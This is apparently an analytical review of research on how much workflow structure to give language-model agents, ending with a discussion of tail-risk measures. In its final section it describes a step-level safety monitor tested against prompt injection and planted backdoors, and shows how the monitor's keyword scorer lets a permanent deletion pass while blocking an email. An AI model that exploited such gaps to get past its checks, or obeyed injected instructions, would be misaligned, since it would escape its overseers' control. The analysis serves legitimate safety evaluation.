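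Without the limit, every agent does best with no workflow, and each extra goal lowers its pass rate, except that the last two rows are identical. An agent can then fail only by stepping over the window at the end of a stage. The window contains five whole numbers, and over a long stretch an agent with an average step of 8 lands on about one whole number in eight, so it hits the window about 62% of the time. The distance to the window hardly matters, so each specified stage adds another window to hit and takes almost no risk away from the remainder.

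As in the earlier simulation, longer workflows also get more draws in total. If the remainder instead received ten draws for every 20 units it covers, the same allowance as the specified stages, the limit would never stop a run early, since even the smallest possible steps would cover the distance within the allowance. The results would then match the last three columns, and no partial specification would beat the run with no workflow.

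So the peak comes from the draw limit, not from the agent becoming less reliable as it works. This matters for the stopping rule, which assumes that tail risk rises more and more steeply with the length of the remainder. For the weakest agent, the tail risk is 0.19 at a length of 20, 0.21 at 40, 0.43 at 60, about 17 at 80 and infinite at 100. The first 20 units add 0.19 and the next 20 add only 0.02, so the curve isn't convex. The theorem also requires the tail risk to be finite, and at 100 it isn't.

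This is close to the reliability cliff that Wang and colleagues list among the exceptions to their rule. The simulation also has two other exceptions on their list, irreversible overshoot and discrete step sizes. Its pass rates still have one peak, as the theorem predicts, even though the theorem excludes these conditions. As with the earlier cliff, a developer who tested the weakest agent by adding one stage at a time might stop before reaching the best workflow.

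The earlier peak for stronger agents has a similar cause. Wang and colleagues attribute it to lower tail risk, but "stronger" here means only that an agent takes larger steps, which carry it further in ten draws but also make it overshoot more often. On a remainder of 40, the tail risk is 0.21 for the weakest agent, 0.47 for the middle one and 0.69 for the strongest. The strongest agent has the advantage only on long remainders, where the others run out of draws. It also incurs a larger penalty for each specified stage, about 0.55 compared with 0.19 for the weakest agent, which is another reason its peak comes earlier.

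Wang and colleagues also found that the final total is further from 100 once the number of stages passes the peak, because the small errors allowed at each stage add up, as they did in the earlier simulation.

The simulation's draw limit resembles real limits on agents, which run out of turns, time, or room for text. A harness that opens a fresh session for each stage resets those limits, so it makes sense there to divide the work until the last piece fits into one session, as the simulation implies. But a numbered list in a prompt, like those in the step-count experiment on Terminal-Bench, doesn't reset any of them.

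### Three steps against ten on a scheduling task

The only evidence from a language model comes from one task in Terminal-Bench 2, `llm-inference-batching-scheduler`, which concerns a scheduler that groups requests to a language model into batches. Wang and colleagues divided the solution into ten steps and revealed only the first few to the agent.

In the version they present, the agent received three steps: read the inputs, identify the feasible sizes, and select the shared shapes. It planned the rest itself, refined its work over several rounds, and completed the task. When given all ten steps, it kept revising its intermediate decisions and never reached the final stages. Wang and colleagues conclude that a short workflow can lead an agent to the right part of the problem and still leave it room to adapt.

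This explanation is plausible. An agent may need to revisit its choice of shapes after seeing how the resulting schedule performs. That is easier when the agent follows its own plan than when it follows a fixed list that moves on after each step.

However, both agents went back over their work. This is described as refinement in the successful run and as being stuck in the failed one. Without a record of the two runs, a reader can't tell whether the agents behaved differently or whether one just found a good schedule sooner.

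The preprint omits most of the details needed to judge the comparison. It doesn't name the model or give the number of runs. It describes revealing the workflow progressively, which suggests several lengths, but reports only two: three steps and ten steps. It gives no results for an agent without a workflow or for any other task. The main text refers readers to an appendix for the full configuration of all experiments, but that appendix covers only the step-count and chart-reading experiments.

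The most important omission is a run with no workflow, because the agent probably didn't need a workflow for this task. The preprint's task list gives GLM-5 an official success rate of 80% on it. Official submissions run each task five times, so this is presumably four successes out of five, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to over 99%. Even so, a three-step workflow can add little if the agent already succeeds four times in five without one.

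The same figure can be used to estimate how easily chance could produce the contrast. Suppose the agent was GLM-5 and the workflow made no difference, so that every run had an 80% chance of success. One run with three steps would then succeed while one run with ten steps failed 16% of the time. If Wang and colleagues ran each length from one to ten once and picked a success to compare with a failed full workflow, the chance of finding such a contrast would be about 20%. If three steps always worked and ten never did, the observed result would be certain, but even that extreme assumption makes the result from a single pair of runs only about six times as likely as it would be with no effect.

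If the ten steps came from a known solution, the first three may have revealed which approach to take. "Select the shared shapes" is already part of an answer, unlike a neutral first step such as "run the tests". The agent might then have succeeded more because of a good hint than because of the freedom that followed. The other seven steps presumably contained hints too, so this wouldn't explain why the longer list failed, but it would limit what a developer who doesn't know the solution could expect from writing three steps.

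The scheduler is also one of the tasks in the step-count experiment, where GLM-5 attempted it with ten different workflows, each covering the whole task. More data on it may therefore exist, but the preprint reports only totals over all tasks, so readers can't tell whether full workflows usually fail on this one.

### The claim about pass rates

According to the preprint's abstract, specifying only the initial steps "can achieve higher pass rate than fully structured workflows". The simulation supports the claim that this is possible. With ten draws per stage, the weakest agent has a pass rate of 46% when three stages are specified and 39% with a full workflow. The difference is much larger for the strongest agent, but that agent does best with no stages specified.

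The list of contributions includes a stronger claim, that partial harnesses outperform full workflows on the simulated tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2. The case study can't support the claim about Terminal-Bench 2, because one success and one failure on a single task are too few runs to compare pass rates. The step-count experiment can't support it either, because all of its workflows cover the whole task.

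The case study can illustrate the strategy, but it gives no estimate of how often the strategy helps or by how much. Estimating this would require specifying the same workflow up to several different points and running the agent many times with each version.

### Workflows that helped from start to finish

Other experiments favour more specification, although most of them change something other than how far the workflow extends. *ResiliBench*, by Ao, Min and colleagues, reports the largest gain from a complete plan. It is a benchmark of 5,040 tasks in which an agent must call software tools that sometimes fail. Each call works with a base probability of 0.8, and the agent has ten conversational turns. Some prompts contained only essential task information, while others added a detailed plan derived from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices with uncertain outcomes.

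The average success rate over seven models was 51.4% without the plan and 62.1% with it. Every model improved, by between 5.8 and 18.3 percentage points. A general instruction to reason step by step had almost no effect, with an average of 50.8%, so the gain came from the plan's content.

The researchers built the environment, so they could use its failure probabilities to calculate a good order of actions for these plans, which few developers can do. The scoring may also favour the plans, since a full success requires the agent to use the tools in the proper sequence, and the plans supply one.

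In the same benchmark, Ao and colleagues also damaged complete plans in seven ways, such as putting steps in the wrong order, omitting them, or letting the instructions drift away from the goal. GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62.2% of the time with damaged plans and 50.5% with no plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 20.0% of the time with damaged plans and 54.3% with no plan. Whether a flawed workflow is better than none therefore depends on the model. Omitting steps is the closest of these changes to partial specification, but a plan with missing steps is different from one that specifies the opening stages and leaves the rest to the agent.

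Evidence that full specification beats no workflow doesn't count against partial specification either. The worked examples of the stopping rule showed that, for the same results at these two extremes, a partial workflow may or may not do better than both, depending on how tail risk grows. ResiliBench tests only the two extremes, so its result is compatible with both cases.

### Specifications, memories and procedures

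*CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that reproduces machine-learning papers. The system first turns a paper into a structured specification that lists what to implement, how the parts depend on one another, and how to evaluate the result. A strong planning model then divides the work among cheaper models, which write and repair the code. On the 20 papers in the PaperBench benchmark, the average score was 29.87 with the specification step and 24.14 when the planning model read the paper directly. The average cost per paper was also lower with the specification step, at $7.91 compared with $10.08.

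The researchers removed only the special procedure for writing the specification. Planning, coding and repair followed in the same order in both versions, so the experiment compares two ways of carrying out the opening of a complete workflow. The result suggests that a careful opening is worth the extra work, which fits the case for specifying the opening stages. However, the experiment did not test whether the later stages should have been left to the agent.

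Lessons about workflow length are even harder to draw from *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper's harness learns from failed customer-service conversations. After each one, it records what went wrong, both in a memory and in a graph of situations and recommended next actions, and it retrieves the relevant entries in later conversations. The complete harness passed 83.09% of tasks on the benchmark τ²-Bench. It passed 79.50% without the graph, 77.34% without the memory, and 73.38% when a generic procedure replaced the one that decides what to record.

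The largest drop therefore came from removing a procedure that runs only after the conversation has ended, so the agent never follows it during a task. The graph is the part most like a workflow, and removing it lowered the score by 3.6 points, or about ten tasks out of 278. That is roughly one standard error if the two sets of runs are treated as independent. The graph also has no end point that could be moved earlier or later, because it supplies advice whenever a situation resembles an earlier failure, at any point in the conversation.

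### Detailed and loose briefs

In the master's dissertation *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) tested something closer to the choice a developer faces between writing a long brief and a short one. Milsom gave an agent based on GPT-4o twelve office tasks, each in two versions. The short brief stated the outcome and left most of the method open. The detailed one could name the exact files, the output columns, the calculation rules and where to deliver the result. For one task, comparing a trust's beneficiaries in two sets of records, it also listed five steps.

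With the detailed briefs, the agent completed four of the twelve tasks instead of two, and passed 34 of 49 checkpoints instead of 24. It took slightly more steps on average (12.3 compared with 10.8), but the average cost fell from about 14 cents to 12 because the agent wasted fewer attempts.

All ten extra checkpoints came from four tasks. In those tasks the agent had mostly failed to find or open its files, and the detailed brief gave their locations. On the three tasks that required it to combine results and communicate them, the pass rate stayed at about 35% with either brief. Even with the detailed brief, the agent failed to send messages or update other systems.

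Both briefs cover the whole task, so Milsom varied how much the agent knew, not where the workflow stopped. The result does suggest that details such as file paths are worth writing down, because the agent would otherwise have to search for them and they stay useful whatever plan it adopts. A developer could include them even in a brief that specifies no stages.

### With and without stages before coding

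Only one of these five studies removes stages from a workflow and leaves the work to the agent. In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) asked agents to add 32 features to five software projects. In one condition the agent started coding at once, and in another it first wrote a specification, then a plan, then a list of tasks. A language model rated the results from 1 to 5. The average was 3.46 without the preparatory stages and 3.51 with them.

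The difference is tiny, and its direction varies between projects. The score rose in three and fell in two, with the largest fall, from 3.75 to 3.35, in Airflow. The staged version was also allowed 90 minutes per feature, compared with 40 for the direct version, so any bias in the comparison favours the staged version.

The judge model's scores may also be unreliable. Taghavi and Bhavani tested a version of the staged workflow that added automatic checks of the project before and after each stage, and the judge scored it 0.15 higher than the version without checks. In 60 blind comparisons of results from six tasks, however, people preferred the version without checks 19 times and the version with checks 8 times, and called the other 33 a tie. Six tasks are too few to be conclusive, but if human preferences may not match a difference of 0.15 in the judge's scores, a difference of 0.05 is very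 little evidence that one workflow is better.

The staged version, which Taghavi and Bhavani call "Full", runs from the request to the finished code, but its three added stages all come before any coding, and the agent writes the plan and task list that it then follows. A developer could equally call this a partial specification, since it sets out three opening stages and leaves much of the work to the agent. On that reading, the experiment compares partial specification with no workflow and finds almost no difference. The claim about partial specification needs a comparison with a version in which the harness also specifies the coding steps, and the experiment has no such version.

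## Whether stronger models need less structure

Wang and colleagues predict that stronger agents need fewer specified stages. Their experiments with language models can't test this, because the step-count experiment used GLM-5 for every run and the scheduling case study doesn't compare models. The evidence has to come from studies that ran several models under several harnesses.

A harness supplies order, memory and checking that a weak model lacks, so one expectation is that its value falls as models improve. The opposite expectation is that only a capable model benefits from structure, because structure is hard to use.

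Both can be true, because a weak agent may have a high tail risk and be bad at carrying out specified stages. In the worked example of the stopping rule, each stage carries a penalty of 0.08, and the agent does best with three stages. For a weaker agent with twice the tail risk, the first stage would remove 0.36. But if that agent gets through a stage only 65% of the time, the penalty is 0.43, and the best workflow has no stages. The stronger agent, with half the original tail risk, does best with one. The best number of stages therefore goes from none to three to one as the agent improves.

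### Richer harnesses and longer workflows

Most of the relevant studies compare a rich harness with a bare one. A richer harness has more tools, memory or checks, but the agent still decides what to do next, whereas a longer workflow adds sub-goals that the agent has to meet in order. A developer can vary the two separately, for example by giving an agent a ten-line list of sub-goals and only a command line, or many tools and no list.

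In the stopping rule, a new tool or check lowers the tail risk of the remainder, the stage cost, or both, without itself changing the number of stages. The best number of stages can therefore change even if the model stays the same. In the worked example, a new check that halves the tail risk and leaves the stage cost the same would reduce the best number of stages from three to one, as switching to the stronger agent would.

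A rich harness can replace part of a workflow. A finding that strong models gain less from rich harnesses is only indirect evidence that they need fewer workflow stages.

### Gains that shrink as models improve

In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten open-weight models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families in two harnesses. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line, while OpenCode is a full product that provides dedicated tools and manages the model's input. On 300 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode led by 6.00 percentage points with Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model in the study, and by 2.67 points with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. The lead narrowed gradually across the models in between.

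These leads are 18 tasks and 8 tasks. If the two harnesses had different outcomes on 15% of the tasks, each lead would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the drop from one lead to the other would be about as large as its own standard error. The gradual narrowing makes chance a less likely explanation, but the trend is still weak evidence on its own.

Public results on an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, show a steeper decline. According to Hu and colleagues, the harness OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 9.6 points to 4.1. SWE-agent has the four-phase plan described earlier, so this second comparison is closer to a comparison of workflows. But SWE-agent also has its own tools, and the total scores can't separate their effect from the plan's.

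The lead in points shrinks partly because a stronger model leaves fewer failures to prevent. A third harness, listed as "Tools", led mini-SWE-agent by 10.4, 7.5 and 5.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. As a share of mini-SWE-agent's failures, those leads were 22%, 21% and 17%, which is proportionally a much smaller decline. For OpenHands the share fell from 29% to 16%, so having fewer failures to prevent doesn't explain all of the decline.

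Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, found a similar difference when strong models wrote harnesses for weaker ones. The test had 3,900 questions about what people in short scenarios know, believe or want. Each strong model, or builder, received 195 labelled examples and could write prompts, rules and code around a fixed target model. Across five builders, the harnesses raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 48.8% to 75.0%, and that of the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash from 76.1% to 87.1%.

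The gain in accuracy correlated with the room for improvement (r = 0.75). This is partly because both are calculated by subtracting the same baseline, the gain from the new accuracy and the room from 100%. The cases where a harness lowered accuracy are more informative. GPT-5.4-mini never did worse with a harness, but Gemini 3.5 Flash did worse in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and benchmark. With a harness, Gemini's accuracy fell from 98% to 96% on one benchmark and rose from 49% to 92% on another.

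So the same model gained or lost depending on how well it already did the task. This suggests that a developer should look at which stages of a workflow the agent gets wrong on its own, since its overall strength is a poor guide to how it will do at any one stage. The comparison is loose, however, because the questions don't require long runs and much of the gain came from code that answered questions without the model. When GPT-5.4-mini was the target, code and rules answered about 94% of the questions on the benchmark easiest to automate.

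### Structure that only capable models can use

The DeepSeek results show signs of the threshold that the second expectation implies. DeepSeek-R1, the weakest of the five models, gained little from OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro. It averaged only 9 steps per task in OpenCode, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 gained more. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest, the two harnesses nearly tied at 34.3% and 33.7%. This resembles the none-three-one pattern in the example above, but one weak model isn't enough to establish a threshold.

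On more open-ended tasks, stronger models gained more from OpenCode. ProgramBench asks an agent to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, and only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, which asks an agent to complete a practical task using a given code repository, OpenCode started to help at Qwen3.6-Max in the Qwen family and at DeepSeek-V3.1 in the DeepSeek family.

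Hu and colleagues point out that software repairs follow a fairly fixed routine, which models may have learned in training, while the open-ended tasks require an agent to design more of its own approach. If they are right, a strong model may not need a developer to tell it to reproduce a bug, but may still benefit from structure on unfamiliar work. The samples contained only 70 and 54 tasks, so a few tasks could shift the point at which OpenCode starts to help.

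Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested something closer to a workflow. GAIA is a benchmark of questions whose answers require searching the web, reading files and calculating. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting data, then ran five models with three scaffolds, making three attempts at each of 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2). The scaffolds were:

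- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which the model writes a short plan of next steps, acts on it, judges the answer, and revises the plan if the answer isn't good enough.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a detailed plan without using any tools, and a fresh prompt then has the same model carry it out.

The table gives the accuracy on attempts that ended without a technical error.

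| Model | ReAct, Level 1 | Planner-actor-rater, Level 1 | Planner-then-executor, Level 1 | ReAct, Level 2 | Planner-actor-rater, Level 2 | Planner-then-executor, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 49% | 23% | 32% | 53% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 79% | 80% | 52% | 75% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83% | 81% | 84% | 56% | 85% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 79% | 83% | 84% | 69% | 75% | 86% |
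| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 84% | 85% | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so they are the fairest pair to compare. Haiku, the weakest model, scored about half as high when following a complete plan written in advance as when working from a short plan it could revise. The other four models lost at most three points with the complete plan, and Gemini gained 11 points at Level 2. This suggests that the stronger models are better at following a complete plan.

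That isn't the same as needing one, and the comparison has other limits. Haiku wrote its own plans, so it may have failed because the plans were bad rather than because it couldn't follow them. The planner-actor-rater scaffold also checks the final answer, while planner-then-executor doesn't. Planner-then-executor still requires the model to plan, whereas a developer's workflow could spare a weak model that work.

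### How the comparison affects the trend

Starace had predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models. Among the Claude models at Level 1, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as predicted. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

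These figures exclude attempts broken by a software fault that affected the Claude models in the two planning scaffolds but not in ReAct. Counting the broken attempts as wrong reduces the Level 2 gap for Opus from 28 points to 14. Excluding them could exaggerate the gap if the fault occurred more often on harder questions. ReAct also had a web browser instead of the search tool and no text editor, so the different tools may explain part of the gap. Even so, the results do not support a general rule that stronger models are less sensitive to their harness.

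Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, show that a trend can go in either direction depending on the measure. They ran five harnesses, including their own, Mingbird, on four models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Each of the 18 tasks required the agent to produce files, which a program scored from 0 to 1.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Mingbird | pi | OpenCode | goose | mini-swe-agent |
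|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 3.7 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 4.7 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.15 |

The gap between the best and worst harness rises from 0.65 with the smallest model to 0.82 with the largest, while Mingbird's lead over its best rival falls from 0.48 to 0.08. Harnesses therefore seem to matter more as models grow by the first measure, but less by the second.

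Neither trend is reliable. The harness mini-swe-agent requires every reply to contain a command in a set format, which the three Qwen models often failed to provide, so its scores stayed low while those of the other harnesses rose. With the largest model, Mingbird and goose both had full marks on 8 of the 18 tasks, which left Mingbird little room to extend its lead. The 3.7-billion model belongs to a different family from the other three, so any peak or dip there may not be due to size. Wang and Huang conclude that they can't tell from their data whether the effect of the harness grows or shrinks.

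The same caution applies to OpenCode's shrinking lead on SWE-bench Pro. That lead depends on both how fast models improve in the bare harness and how much they gain from the rich one. If models have trained heavily on repairing code from a command line, the lead will shrink on those tasks even if structure is no less useful in general.

### Parts worth removing and parts worth keeping

Tests that switch off one part of a harness at a time are more useful than comparisons of whole harnesses for deciding which parts to remove when a better model arrives, because whole-harness comparisons don't separate the effects of individual parts. Some of these tests come from developers reporting on their own products.

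Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Mingbird* that a harness for small models has to supply the procedural control that a large model supplies for itself. They designed Mingbird around completion checks, which reject, for instance, a model's claim to have finished when required files are missing. Switching off most of these checks lowered the average score by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.25).

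Their later experiment ran a similar test at four model sizes. The checks added 0.080 and 0.117 with the two smallest models and practically nothing with the two larger ones (0.003 and −0.004). All four confidence intervals include zero, so the decline is uncertain. Still, these practitioners report that the central feature of their own design may stop being useful within a fairly small range of model sizes.

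Mingbird's rule against repeated tool calls mattered more. At 0.75 billion parameters it added 0.41, although the size of this effect is uncertain because each task was run only once. On eight tasks, the agent produced at least one required file with the full harness but none without the rule, and the reverse never happened. In the harness pi, an agent with a model of this size made the same failing directory request 273 times, until its context window was full. A longer workflow would do little to help such an agent, because the agent would get stuck in the first stage.

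Different components helped much stronger models. Hu and colleagues added components one at a time to mini-SWE-agent and ran the two strongest models in their study on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. The bare harness scored 42.9 with Qwen3.7-Max and 45.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files added 4.6 and 3.5 points. Automatically shortening the accumulated text reduced the scores by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it removed requirements the agent still needed. A task list that the agent wrote and updated itself gave only small gains.

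Helper agents that followed the usual phases of software development (requirements, architecture, coding, testing and repair) lowered the score with both models. Helpers designed for this benchmark, which studied the existing program's behaviour, compared the new program with it and reviewed the result, raised the scores by 5.9 and 4.5 points. A generic division of the work may therefore do little for a strong model, while a division that fits the task still helps. But the main agent decided when to call each helper, so these results don't show what would happen if a harness made the same phases compulsory.

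Strong models can also start a task badly. In one ProgramBench run with the bare harness, the agent ran 133 exploratory tests on the existing program, and the program it then wrote passed 25% of the benchmark's tests. With the full harness, it ran 43 exploratory tests and passed 68%. On another task, the agent with the bare harness started writing after only three exploratory tests and passed 62%, compared with 75% after 45 tests with the full harness. Hu and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, so the results don't show how large the gain typically is. They do suggest that starting with an exploration stage could help even a strong model, as long as the stage allows different amounts of exploration.

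Stronger models may also write better structure. Qian and colleagues found that harnesses written by Claude Opus 4.7 raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy to 71% when Opus used little reasoning to write them, and to 86% when it used the most. GPT-5.4-mini also raised its own accuracy by 17 to 22 points with harnesses it wrote. Agents in SkillsBench, by contrast, did worse with skills they had written, perhaps because they had no labelled examples to test them on. If stronger models also write workflows whose stages have fewer drawbacks, the best number of stages could rise as models improve, even as the tail risk that stages are meant to remove falls.

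### What a harness can compute that its model cannot

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that some structure will stay useful. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, prove that a harness can solve a problem that the model inside it can't solve alone, even though the model carries out each step easily. The problem is to decide whether a path exists between two points in a network of one-way links. The harness asks the model only whether there is a link from one given point to another, and searches as follows:

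1. Mark the starting point as visited and put it on a waiting list.
2. Take a point from the list and ask the model about links from it to each unvisited point.
3. Mark every point it links to as visited and add it to the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search reaches the target or the list is empty.

For a network of $N$ points, this takes at most $N^2$ questions and memory proportional to $N$. Without the harness, the model has to decide from a description of the whole network.

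The proof that a transformer can't find a path in every case compares two classes of problems. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve when their gates can take majority votes. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in this class. $\mathsf{NL}$ contains the problems that a nondeterministic computer can solve with very little memory, and finding a path is one of the hardest of these. If such a transformer could find a path in every case, all of $\mathsf{NL}$ would be inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

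A short stretch of written reasoning doesn't change the result. If the input has length $n$ and the model writes about $c \log_2(n+1)$ symbols from an alphabet of size $a$, the number of possible texts is about

$$a^{c\log_2(n+1)} = (n+1)^{c\log_2 a}$$

The number of possible texts grows only polynomially with $n$, so a circuit of moderate size can check them all in parallel with two extra layers. The reasoning therefore doesn't take the model outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

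The theorem doesn't apply to models that reason at length or whose depth grows with the problem. It also concerns all possible networks, including very large ones, so a model may still solve the cases that arise in practice.

Experiments by Gai and colleagues suggest that larger models can be trained to do without a particular harness. On competition mathematics, a harness that made 85 calls to Qwen3-1.7B and combined the attempts in a tree reached 43.6% accuracy. When they trained the same model to reproduce this process in a single pass, its accuracy levelled off near 36%. The same training on a 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap.

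A stronger model may still gain from a larger harness. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model built for olympiad proofs, showed no clear gain from trees of up to seven calls but did gain from a much larger tree. A developer who tested it only with small trees could have wrongly concluded that it no longer needed a harness.

These harnesses provide repeated calls and a memory of earlier results, neither of which requires a developer to divide the task into stages. Under a partial specification, the agent still has its loop, memory and tools after the last specified stage. With a tool for running code, it could write and run the path search itself. The theorem is therefore a reason to keep a loop and memory around a strong model, but it doesn't favour a ten-stage workflow over a three-stage one.

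## Structure as protection against rare severe failures

A developer might keep a workflow that no longer raises a strong agent's pass rate, hoping it will prevent the one run in thousands that does serious damage. The pass rate cannot show whether the workflow does this, and neither can the stopping rule, because its "tail risk" does not account for severity.

### How to measure the worst runs

Finance has two standard measures of bad outcomes. Let $X$ be the loss from a run, for instance the hours people spend repairing the damage. The value at risk (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the smallest loss that at least a share $\alpha$ of runs stay within:

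$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = \min\{x : P(X \le x) \ge \alpha\}$$

With $\alpha = 0.95$, at least 95% of runs lose no more than this amount, and it makes no difference how much the others lose. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does depend on them, because it is the average loss over the worst share $1-\alpha$ of runs:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \text{VaR}_u \, du$$

Two hypothetical agents each repair the date program in 80% of runs, and these successful runs cause no loss. Each of agent A's failures takes 2 hours to clean up. Agent B's failures usually take 1 hour, but one run in 1,000 damages a database and takes 201 hours.

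| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Average loss per run | 0.4 hours | 0.4 hours |
| VaR at 95% | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| CVaR at 95% | 2 hours | 5 hours |
| CVaR at 99.9% | 2 hours | 201 hours |

The pass rate and the average loss are the same for both agents. Agent B has the lower value at risk, because the database failure lies beyond the 95% line. Agent A has the lower CVaR, but the gap depends heavily on $\alpha$. At a level of 80%, the worst fifth of runs contains all the failures and nothing else, so both agents have a CVaR of 2 hours.

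The choice of $\alpha$ therefore matters, and developers mostly make it by hand. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single language model to adapt to whatever CVaR level the user requests. It suggests that future work could calibrate the level with data on people's behaviour or preferences.

A bigger difficulty is that testing can easily miss the worst runs. A developer would need about 3,000 runs of agent B for a 95% chance of observing the database failure once, and a test of 100 runs would miss it nine times out of ten. A company that ran the agent 10,000 times a day would see the failure about ten times a day.

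*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by working in stages. It collects cases above a moderate level of severity, samples further among them to find more severe ones, and multiplies the conditional probabilities of passing each level. If one case in ten passes each level, three levels are enough to reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Automated searches for prompts that trigger bad behaviour also find failures, but they change the mix of prompts, so they don't show how often the failures would occur in ordinary use.

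Another option is to start the test at a dangerous decision. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) cut off recorded agent runs at a safety-critical decision and asked 20 models for the next thought and action. They made 1,249 test items from 157 runs by varying factors such as the scale of the harm and whether anyone could reverse it. This measures what an agent does at a dangerous point, but not how often it reaches one.

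### A risk budget for the whole run

Pan, Tian and colleagues apply a measure close to CVaR to the individual steps of a run. Their method, which they describe in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, works as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a call to a tool.
2. The harness draws 200 possible outputs for that action and gives each one a risk cost.
3. It averages the 11 highest costs, with slightly more weight on the higher ones.
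4. It compares this average with what is left of a budget of 20, which the whole run shares.
5. If the average fits, the action goes ahead and uses up part of the budget. If it doesn't, the harness rejects the action, returns to the previous state and has the agent choose another. When all retries fail (three, for example), the run ends with a safe standard answer.

The highest of the 11 costs has only about 5% more weight than the lowest, so the average nearly equals the CVaR at 95%. Because the steps share one budget, a run that has already taken several risks has less room for another, even if each step would pass a separate check.

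The result depends on the risk costs. To set them, code first sorts each call into one of four levels, with base values of 0.5, 2, 6 and 12, by checking for personal data, outside addresses, and dangerous words in the tool's name and arguments. The code multiplies the base value by 0.8 for reading, 1.3 for writing, 1.8 for sending and 2.2 for irreversible actions, and raises the result further for outside targets and personal data. GPT-5 mini then rates the same call, and the final cost combines the two ratings.

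The coded part alone can score an email higher than a permanent deletion. The name `send_email` contains two words from the published list of dangerous ones, which puts the tool at the top level. A message to a colleague therefore scores at least 12 × 1.8 = 21.6, more than the whole budget. The name `delete_volume` contains only one such word, so if nothing else in the call raises a flag, a permanent deletion scores about 6 × 2.2 = 13.2 and fits within the budget. GPT-5 mini's rating may correct such cases, but then the protection depends on the judgement of a small language model.

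### What the budget achieved, and how much the scorer matters

Pan and colleagues tested the method mainly against attacks that try to make an agent take harmful actions. Averaged over four models, the method reduced the success rate of malicious instructions in the user's prompt from 76.9% without a defence to 45.2%. The rate fell from 48.6% to 29.7% for instructions hidden in tool results, and from 85.2% to 35.2% for planted backdoors.

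At the chosen settings, the method didn't reduce ordinary task success. Without attacks, the success rate was 61.8% with no defence and 63.6% with the method. The main drawback was computation, which rose to 2.34 times the undefended level, mostly because of the sampling. Tighter budgets lower task success, though, because they block more harmless steps, and Pan and colleagues accept that the method may reject useful work.

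These results are useful evidence about attacks, but they don't measure protection against rare accidents. The tests supplied the attacks, and undefended agents gave in to between about half and 85% of them, so failures were common. It remains unknown how often the method would stop an agent that makes a destructive mistake once in 1,000 ordinary runs.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from looking at the worst samples. When Pan and colleagues used the average of all the costs instead, attacks through the user's prompt succeeded 78.9% of the time, about as often as with no defence. But the overall average is never higher than the average of the worst samples, so the same budget of 20 became looser, and a fairer comparison would have lowered it. Task success also fell, to 58.9%, which a looser budget wouldn't explain. Removing the extra weights on the highest costs raised attack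 success to 62.5%, which is hard to explain because those weights differ by only 5%.

The evidence on the scorer's reliability is weaker than it looks. A chart of the worst risk costs shows large reductions, but it uses the same scorer as the method. If the scorer underestimates the risk of deletions, the method will allow them and the chart won't show them. The prompt for GPT-5 mini also has an optional field for the attacker's goal. If the experiments filled it in, the scorer had information that no deployed system would have.

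Pan and colleagues report a false positive rate of 36.68% and a false negative rate of 3.93% for GPT-4o with their defence on the benchmark AgentDojo, compared with 43.26% and 47.51% for the agent with no defence. But an agent with no defence doesn't flag anything, so it can't have false positives. For all seven methods compared, the false positive rate is 100% minus the task success rate, and the false negative rate is the attack success rate. These figures therefore repeat the main results and don't test the scorer.

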